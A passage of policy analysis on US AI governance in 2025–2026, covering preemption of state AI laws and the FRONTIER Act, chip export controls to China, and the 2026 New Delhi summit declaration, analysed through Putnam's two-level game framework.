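In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December after objections from both parties. Republican critics included Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. Trump then signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump used indirect means. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce. The Commerce Department was to list burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. Two independent regulators were to look for ways to preempt state rules using existing federal law. Trump also asked his advisers to draft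 a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws except those on child safety, which addressed one of the objections raised in July.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group led by Alan Butler, had contested every federal preemption move since the order. States, including New York and Illinois, continued to legislate after the order.

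The White House sent Congress its proposals on March 20, 2026. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes a framework with seven priorities, including protecting children. By then, Blackburn was promoting her own preemption bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, with provisions on liability, model evaluation and young people's safety. Manatt thought the draft was unlikely to advance in its current form. The draft does confirm that Blackburn, who had ensured the moratorium's defeat, was willing to override state laws if she could set the terms.

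### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill, according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that news of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. In Putnam's terms, having no deal had become a worse outcome for her. On June 4, 2026, they and four colleagues, two from each party, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

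The bipartisan draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. In return, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Federally licensed private auditors would check them, and fines could reach $1 million a day.

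Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that Illinois's law would survive, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the preemption clause could cover all three. DLA Piper's reading fits better with the statement from Trahan's office. In a question-and-answer paper, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said that state attorneys general could also enforce the federal standard, so that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure."

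The draft met resistance from several sides. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, said it turned a floor under state laws into "a federal ceiling". The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave it "a hard no". NetChoice, the industry group, objected to the audits because it thought they could expose trade secrets. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". Democrats were divided between those willing to compromise and those who wanted sweeping regulation. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the plan.

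OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework that June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on the blueprint, warned that preemption can take effect quickly, while test methods and a pool of qualified auditors would take years to develop. If Congress enacted preemption and the federal framework at once, state rules could disappear long before anything replaced them.

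### From the FRONTIER Act to the November proposals

Obernolte and Trahan revised their draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, with the same four colleagues. They narrowed the preemption and added a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he expected passing it to be "a pretty heavy lift". His praise appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection published by Trahan's office that includes only favourable reactions and so doesn't show the balance of opinion. One research institute in the collection still asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

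The opposition made the change that matters most for the size of the win-set. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still criticised the preemption clause and the lack of a whistleblower channel. But the group's published terms for a federal framework accept narrow, conditional preemption and include a safety-checking system that the government would run at first. Some of the safety advocates were thus part of the middle group on which a deal depends in Putnam's voting example. The bill went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

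In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a stricter bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report, based on two Senate aides and two other people, of a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators were Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

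Cruz had spent 2023 warning against any requirement for prior approval. A power to block a release is close to such a requirement, so if the report was right, his position had changed considerably, presumably in part because he still wanted preemption. In public he confirmed only that the three were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. They had published no text, and the extent of the blocking power was still disputed.

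House proposals in November would instead set federal rules while keeping stronger state laws in force. On November 19, two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A federal minimum of this kind removes the states' main objection, but companies would lose much of what they wanted from a federal law, since they would still face different rules in different states.

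Any bill not passed by early January 2027 lapses with the current Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but considers a federal standard and closer ties with Europe possible. Trump could still veto a bill that did too little to restrain the states.

### What this means for promises abroad

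The lack of a federal standard limits what a president can promise. The Council of Europe talks are good evidence of this, and Trump's June 2026 order still left reviews of new frontier models voluntary for developers. The FRONTIER Act would let a president tell a foreign government that independent auditors check the largest American developers, and have the law enforced if a developer refused.

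The claim that a president would use the law in that way is an inference. Trahan said the June draft would help the United States "set the global standard on AI", which is an ambition to influence other countries, not a promise to them. The 2025 moratorium would have made matters worse for any future negotiator, because it would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

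Because treaties can override state law, defenders of state authority might oppose an international AI agreement. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law carrying out a treaty on migratory birds, although Missouri argued that the subject was for the states to regulate. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), it struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because the law conflicted with the policy behind executive agreements with Germany and other countries. So an agreement could preempt state law even if it never went to the Senate. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that a treaty obligation did not bind Texas courts without an act of Congress, and that the president could not impose it alone.

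Governors and attorneys general who fought a federal moratorium would have similar grounds to fight a treaty that capped state AI rules. That they would do so is an inference, because their recorded objections in 2025 were to an act of Congress, and the opponents quoted in press accounts of the vote did not mention treaties. Their reaction would also depend on the treaty's terms. A treaty that set minimum standards and left states free to go further would threaten little of what they had defended, although Roy and other conservatives might dislike it for other reasons.

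State laws can also impose rules that American diplomats decline to promise. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies voluntarily promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to do so since January 2026, and most of the leading American laboratories are based in the state. The law also requires these developers to explain how they take international standards into account.

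These laws may make an international agreement easier to reach, because a company that already has to publish its safety plans loses little if Washington promises other governments that it will. But they cannot replace an agreement. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so California cannot offer its rules to China in exchange for similar ones, and Congress could override the state laws at any time. In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called on the frontier laboratories to slow development together until they had made progress on safety. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they described coordinated efforts to pace development as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. None of their three laws requires such coordination, and the lawmakers could only ask the companies for it.

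## Chip exports to China and the security hawks

A bargain with China depends partly on what Washington can offer or withhold, chiefly access to advanced computing chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of them. California's Nvidia designs most of the best ones, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, and a few Dutch and Japanese firms build the machines that chipmakers need. China cannot yet make comparable chips in large numbers, so American export rules affect how much AI its companies can train and run.

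A president can change the rules on chip exports alone. In 2018 Congress gave the executive branch broad power to decide which goods need an export licence, and the Commerce Department uses that power to control chip exports. Trump could therefore offer Xi Jinping chips without asking the Senate, although he would need a new law to make American developers test their models. In early December 2026 Congress was close to taking back part of this power.

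### Biden's controls and the diffusion rule

The Biden administration first required licences for advanced AI chips bound for China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower chip-to-chip connections. The Commerce Department restricted those too in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip, the H20.

The Commerce Department scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Based on Nvidia's published speeds for 8-bit numbers, the H20 does 296 trillion operations per second and scores about 2,400. The H200, from the Hopper generation, scores about 15,800, and the B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000. The 2023 rules covered chips scoring 4,800 or more, along with some with lower scores.

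On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the "AI diffusion rule", which extended the controls to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other adversaries remained barred. About 120 other countries faced national limits on chip purchases, and a government could double its limit by signing an arrangement with Washington on security and export controls. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

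The rule was an open attempt to trade chips for commitments from other governments, and it needed no vote in Congress. Those governments would commit to keeping the technology out of the wrong hands, but not to limiting the models themselves. Nvidia campaigned against the rule. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, and the administration turned to deals with individual countries.

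### Trump's decisions on Nvidia's China sales

The Trump administration first tightened the controls on China by halting sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, but Chinese regulators discouraged local companies from buying the chip.

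In the autumn of 2025, Trump considered allowing some Blackwell sales. After he met Xi in South Korea on October 30, he said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 scores nearly seven times as high as the H20, whose sale to China his administration had halted in April.

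In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule under which it would consider licences to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China case by case. The rule covered chips with performance scores below 21,000, which included Nvidia's Hopper chips but not its newer Blackwell chips. Sellers had to certify that the exports would not cause shortages for American customers, and could ship no more than half as many chips to China as they sold in the United States.

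The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the government charges a 25 percent import tariff, and then go on to China. They probably take this route because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The H200 trade never became large. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then restricted imports to depend less on American technology. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

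Two days later the Commerce Department closed another route to advanced chips. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explained that Chinese companies that could not legally buy leading Nvidia chips had still been able to rent time on them abroad. The department now treats remote access to powerful chips as an export. Cloud companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

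In early December 2026, the United States still barred Blackwell sales to China. It allowed H200 sales with a licence, but Nvidia was not selling any there. Both policies were executive rules that Trump or a successor could change.

### The case for selling

Nvidia and its supporters in the administration want China to depend on American chips. They argue that if Chinese developers write software for Nvidia's products, the United States keeps the income and some influence, while Chinese rivals such as Huawei lose sales that would fund better chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made a similar argument.

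Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had unusual access to the president and lobbied for months before the decision on the H200. Other companies, with the notable exception of Anthropic, joined Nvidia in opposing new laws. In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter asking congressional leaders to keep chip tracking out of the defence bill. The signatories feared that foreigners would see American products as tools of the US government, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

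Some conservatives sided with the industry. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged legislators to leave chip controls out of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, warning that they could harm the American industry.

China's own behaviour weakens the dependence argument, because Beijing could have let its companies rely on the H200 but mostly chose not to. Nvidia's supporters can answer that Beijing learned from years of American controls not to rely on American suppliers, and that is probably partly true. But China's drive to make its own chips began before the controls. The senators who backed a 2025 resolution on the subject put Chinese investment since 2014 at more than $200 billion.

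### What the hawks in Congress want

Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced that resolution on November 6, 2025, days after Trump had ruled out Blackwell sales in a television interview. Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* reported that Coons had called the idea of selling them a "tragic mistake". The cosponsors were the Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Jeanne Shaheen and the Republicans Dave McCormick and Roger Wicker.

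The resolution's sponsors said that a lack of computing power was the main obstacle to China overtaking the United States. They wanted American companies to build the most powerful supercomputers and the next generation of models in America, and wanted chips sold to American firms before Chinese ones. *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, put the American advantage at 43 to 120 times China's computing power. The estimate is very rough, since the upper figure is almost three times the lower, but even the lower figure would be a large lead to give up.

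The resolution would have had no legal force even if the Senate had adopted it. It also praised Trump's action plan and the government's existing controls, which made it easy for Republicans to support. The resolution is therefore good evidence of what hawks in both parties believed, but weaker evidence that they would fight the president over it.

The Senate's version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2026 included the GAIN AI Act, proposed by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The act would have required chip companies to offer their AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. An Nvidia spokesperson described it as an attempt to "solve a problem that does not exist". The version passed by the House had no similar provision, so the two chambers had to negotiate whether the final bill would include it.

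Nvidia lobbied against the chip provision with White House backing, and the negotiators left it out of the final act. The act passed the House by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on December 18, 2025, according to Holland & Knight (2025). Those votes are little evidence of Congress's views on chip exports, because the provision had already been removed. Trump had announced the H200 sales ten days before he signed. In January, the Commerce Department included a version of Banks's idea in its rule by requiring sellers to protect American supply.

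### The chip bills of 2026

Hawks tried again with three bills, each led in the Senate by a Republican but with support from both parties.

| Bill | Lead senator | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Jim Banks | Bars exports of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months, and requires individual licences for less advanced AI chips |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton | Requires tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad, and reports when someone diverts them |
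| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts | Gives allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking machines, then applies American controls to their companies |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the tracking bill 42 to 0 in March. In July Senate leaders agreed to include the three bills in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Banks presented his bill as support for the president, saying in a release that WBIW published as *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that it would "reinforce President Trump's policy". Democrats used the same bills to attack Trump. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, Chuck Schumer accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls", and a White House spokesman replied that Trump's controls were the strictest in modern history. The bills could attract both Trump's supporters and his critics because they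 would write an existing limit into law, which legislators could see as a sign of either loyalty to him or distrust.

Nvidia then lost much of its standing in Congress. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang resigned in November over an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore company Megaspeed whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of connections to Chinese intelligence. In the same account, he returned to the job that month, after Trump had telephoned him twice and JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

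On December 3 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied passing on sensitive information and said Nvidia had never knowingly sold to a customer who would divert chips. Members of both parties were hostile. The Democrat Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading investors, and the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of chips reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

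Shortly before the hearing, Scott had agreed to let the three bills go into the final defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, noted that he had not publicly backed them before. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, he was the last legislator whose agreement the sponsors needed, and House and Senate leaders expected to release the package within days. At the hearing, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting Banks's earlier bill, and asked whether Huang was now in favour.

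None of the three bills had become law by December 5, 2026. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and a president who dislikes one part must accept or veto the whole bill. This puts Trump in the position of Putnam's ratifiers, who can only accept or reject a text that somebody else negotiated.

It is hard to say how strong the hawks would have been without the scandal. Senate leaders had agreed to the bills four months before Huang resigned, so he did not create the support for them. But the July agreement did not guarantee that the bills would become law, since the Senate had passed the GAIN AI Act in 2025 and then lost it in negotiations. The scandal probably mattered most by making it politically risky for any legislator to remove the provisions on Nvidia's behalf.

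### Chinese models in American products

Export controls are meant to keep China's AI behind America's, but hawks also worry about Chinese AI that is already good enough to sell. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China published a report on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap, capable model had surprised American investors that January. The committee found that DeepSeek's service sent Americans' data to China and shaped its answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party. It also concluded that the company had probably trained its model on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, and had used restricted Nvidia chips.

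The same committee and the House Committee on Homeland Security released a second report on November 20, 2026. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced it. The committees had investigated American companies that build consumer products on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They sent their first letters in April to firms including Anysphere, which makes an AI coding tool. They also examined whether American companies have to choose between costly or closed American models and cheap Chinese ones.

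The title repeats Lutnick's word from the year before, with the countries reversed. Hawks and Nvidia's allies agree that dependence on foreign technology gives the supplier power. They disagree about whether selling chips to China makes it dependent on the United States or helps it build models that Americans will come to depend on. The committee's work supports the second view if Chinese developers owe their progress to American chips, but less so if they have succeeded through cheaper methods, because tighter controls would then slow them less than hawks hope.

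SemiAnalysis estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had been smuggled into China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips. If the estimate is about right, Chinese developers' progress is weak evidence of what they could do under controls that worked.

The investigations matter for an AI agreement mainly because they record distrust of China. Legislators who believe Chinese companies copied American models and obtained banned chips will ask how anyone would verify a Chinese promise to restrain AI.

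### How the hawks change what a president can offer

If China demanded Blackwell chips in return for accepting limits on training frontier models, Trump could agree under the rules of early December 2026 by having the Commerce Department change those rules. If the AI OVERWATCH Act became law that month, the sale would be illegal until about June 2028, seven months before Trump's term ends. He could still offer H200-class chips, but the Commerce Department would first have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access.

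Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for those sales. This resembles the Iran review law and may have the same weakness if the president can veto a resolution that blocks a licence. The ban on Blackwell chips does not have this weakness, so it is the provision that narrows the win-set.

Before late 2026, the hawks had a poor record of stopping Trump. He held back Blackwell chips in 2025, but some of his senior advisers also opposed selling them, so the decision was not due to Congress alone. He allowed H200 sales over the objections of hawks in both parties, and the White House helped defeat the GAIN AI Act. The claim that the hawks can now stop him rests mostly on the three pending bills. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) went as far as to say that the president "may have no choice but to bargain" with Congress.

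Controls could also make an agreement with China easier, because Beijing has a reason to negotiate only if it wants relief from something. Some evidence suggests it does. After news in July that the three bills would go into the defence bill, the Chinese embassy condemned them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The H200 arrangement followed the 2025 summit, and Chinese companies have gone to considerable trouble to smuggle chips and rent them abroad.

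But Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it would concede little in exchange for older chips. It may value Blackwell chips and the Dutch and Japanese machines more, since those would help it catch up, but the bills would withhold them. The United States had also won no restraint on AI in exchange for chips by the end of 2025. The October summit produced a trade truce, including a pause in new Chinese controls on rare earth minerals, but no limits on either country's models.

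Export controls give the United States leverage only if China believes that the president can lift them. A president with full discretion can offer to lift them in exchange for Chinese limits on AI, but can also trade them away for soybean purchases. A president bound by Congress can truthfully say that Blackwell chips are not for sale, much as American negotiators pointed to the Senate during the Panama talks. This makes it easier to refuse Chinese demands for chips, but leaves the president with less to offer in return for limits on AI. Because the proposed ban would expire after 18 months, China could still bargain over whether Congress renews it.

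Hawks are more open to agreements that do not involve chips. An arrangement to report AI accidents, for example, would raise few of their concerns. They also actively want an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan on a common policy for chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act would give the State and Commerce Departments a mandate to negotiate one and a threat to use if talks fail. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, the country's largest maker of these machines, which expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China. During negotiations, the bill's sponsors replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission.

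### Where hawks and safety advocates vote together

Warren, who backs all three bills, mostly speaks of national security and corporate greed, as do many Democrats. Safety advocates often support the same chip controls, some because they hope a larger American lead would give developers time to be careful. Others are interested in chips because governments could use them to check whether anyone was training a model above an agreed limit, since large stocks of chips are easier to find and count than software.

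Klobuchar has supported both causes. She cosponsored the Coons-Cotton resolution in 2025, and in September 2026 she helped negotiate the Senate bill that might let the government block unsafe models. But the resolution does not call for slower development. Its sponsors want to use America's lead to build the most powerful systems first, so safety advocates who hope to use that lead to slow down are relying on people with a different goal.

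The two groups would therefore probably disagree about an agreement that limited both countries. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Banks said that no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). A senator who believes that has little reason to accept limits on American models, even if China accepts them too.

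Some controls may also make such a ceiling harder to check. SemiAnalysis expects that the November rule on remote access may lead Chinese laboratories to train their models at home and use foreign data centres only to run them. American officials can ask a cloud company in Malaysia who its customers are, but they have no such access in China. Cotton's tracking requirement would help monitor American chips exported legally, but a US-China limit on training would also have to cover chips that China makes itself and data centres in the United States, where hawks would probably not welcome Chinese inspectors.

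## The New Delhi declaration of 2026

On February 20, 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In the same speech, which the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he warned other governments against international efforts that were "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The next day India published the summit's declaration, which has no legal force. Its signatories included the United States, the rest of the G7, China and Russia.

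The same administration had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier. Neither document needed a vote in Congress, so the two decisions make a better comparison than those at Seoul and Paris, which were made under different presidents.

### What the signatories agreed to

The declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the list of signatories, has seven "chakras", or pillars, each with at least one voluntary project. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is meant to widen access to computing and other AI resources. The Global AI Impact Commons is meant to help countries copy uses of AI that have worked elsewhere, and the Trusted AI Commons collects security tools, benchmarks and good practice. The science pillar has a network of research institutions, and the social empowerment pillar has a platform for sharing know-how. The pillar for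 workers has guiding principles on retraining and a playbook. The last pillar, on energy and infrastructure, has principles for efficient AI and another playbook.

The signatories mostly "take note" of these, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a document without endorsing it, and do not promise to carry out any of them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short text, and the signatories promise to respect "national sovereignty" and "national laws".

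CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, pointed out that the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. Governments had warned at Bletchley of "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models, but in New Delhi they agreed only that understanding "potential security aspects remains important", and recognised "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration also does not mention human rights, climate change, testing before release, or the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had planned at Seoul.

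Safety advocates and critics of the industry were mostly disappointed. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, as saying that the American signature proved the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Alexandra Reeves Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology complained to Axios (2026) of a "dwindling focus on concrete deliverables" from one summit to the next. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns on AI safety, was milder, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential".

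Published counts of the signatories differ because countries kept joining. *Dawn* reported 86 countries on the day of publication. The copy on the website of the Indian embassy in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 87, and the ministry's list adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala.

### Why this text and not the Paris one

| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
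|---|---|---|
| Safety | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as one aim among several, and a short paragraph praising Bletchley and Seoul | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, without the word "safety" |
| Inclusion | "Inclusive" AI, with attention to gender equality and linguistic diversity | Access to AI for "all sections of society", with no mention of gender or diversity |
| Sustainability | AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet" | "Energy efficient" AI, with no mention of climate or the environment |
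| International bodies | Support for a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel | No mention of the United Nations |
| Commitments | Non-binding, with a few small projects | Non-binding, with small projects mostly labelled voluntary |
| Signatories | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the United States or Britain | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including China, the United States and Britain |

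Neither legal force nor China's signature can explain why the United States refused the Paris text and signed the New Delhi declaration, because neither text was binding and China signed both. Safety is also a weak explanation, because the Paris text had so little safety language that removing what remained can't have mattered much, although it would have pleased the administration.

The changes that probably made the text more acceptable to the United States concerned inclusion, sustainability and the United Nations. Press accounts in 2025 had named all three as American objections, and the New Delhi declaration either omitted each one or reworded it in terms of access and efficiency. The administration had not dropped these objections. In his speech, Kratsios still attacked "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", and he criticised the UN dialogue by name.

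It is less clear who moved the declaration in this direction. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft sent to EU governments on February 10, is nearly identical to the final version and already included the references to sovereignty and the repeated "voluntary". The wording was largely settled ten days before Kratsios spoke, so he could reject global governance knowing that the declaration would not create any.

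The draft doesn't show which government had asked for what. India had its own reasons to prefer a text about access and growth, and it wanted as many signatures as possible. CEPA thought the declaration was broad "by design". If India did write it with the American refusal in Paris in mind, then that refusal had gained the United States something, because other governments had learned that Washington would really walk away. Putnam argues that a small win-set can help a negotiator in this way.

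Britain refused to sign the Paris text, officially because it was too weak on global governance and national security. It then signed the New Delhi text, which is vague about security and omits global governance. This makes the official explanation for Paris harder to believe and strengthens the suspicion that Britain was staying close to Washington, though it may have signed in New Delhi simply because it wanted good relations with India.

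The same might be true of the United States. The two summits had different hosts as well as different texts, and a government that wanted something from India had more reason to sign India's declaration, whatever its content.

### What the administration wanted in New Delhi

The American delegation came to New Delhi to promote the American AI Exports Program. Trump had started the program by executive order in July 2025 to sell foreign governments the American "stack" of chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios led the delegation, which included Jacob Helberg, the State Department's senior official for economic affairs, William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and Sergio Gor, the ambassador to India.

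The delegation announced several additions to the programme in New Delhi:

- Under a "National Champions Initiative", the Commerce Department would include a partner country's own leading AI companies in the package it buys.
- American lending and development agencies would help poorer countries to pay, and the Treasury would start a new fund at the World Bank.
- The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, would recruit people with technical skills to help install the systems.
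- NIST would work on common standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Kratsios appealed to the hosts' fear of depending on foreigners. He argued that no country could realistically make every part of an AI system itself, and that the practical way to achieve "sovereignty" was to buy American equipment and run it at home under local law. He promised that American companies would build the infrastructure and told buyers "it's yours". A buyer might reasonably doubt this, because replacement chips and model updates would still come from the United States.

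The commercial interest was large. Kratsios said that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms were outside the United States, and that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported a "$200 billion boost" for India from the summit. The administration also needed to repair relations with India, because Trump had put 50 percent tariffs on many Indian goods the previous August. Refusing to sign would have embarrassed a host that the administration wanted as a customer. In Putnam's terms, no agreement would have been worse for the administration in New Delhi than in Paris, where it had been content to quarrel with the Europeans.

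The exports programme was also the administration's substitute for the institutions it rejected. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the aim as setting standards in practice by getting other countries to build on American technology. A country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on American models will probably adopt American technical standards too, regardless of what the United Nations recommends.

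This was close to ideal for American supporters of light regulation, because the government would help companies find and finance foreign customers and the declaration gave those companies no new duties. MeriTalk noted that the phrase "industry-led voluntary measures" closely matched the administration's views. Dawn reported that on the day of Kratsios's speech the United States signed a separate declaration with India, promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

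Security hawks also gained from India's decision to join Pax Silica, an American-led group set up in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Asianet Newsable reported that American officials welcomed India as a partner against "surveillance states". Kratsios told Ratna in a Fox News interview that the exports programme was not "about any one competitor". That is hard to reconcile with the administration's July 2025 action plan, which presented exports as a way to keep allies from depending on Chinese suppliers.

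China also signed the declaration, but hawks had little reason to object because it did not promise China chips or American restraint. Hawks had no vote on the text, so any claim that they approved of it is an inference from its terms.

Promoting AI exports while protecting security became harder once American models became more dangerous, because a promise of sovereignty means less to foreign buyers if Washington can delay the product. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among officials and experts that July. By then the government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, and participants said that many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. Some firms abroad were turning to Chinese models that were cheaper or easier to get.

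### The refusals at the United Nations

The administration took a much harder line at the United Nations in New York. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the two bodies that the Paris signatories had supported, a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution passed by consensus, which means the United States let it through. It did not do so for fear of standing alone. At the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States demanded a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and lost 114 to 1.

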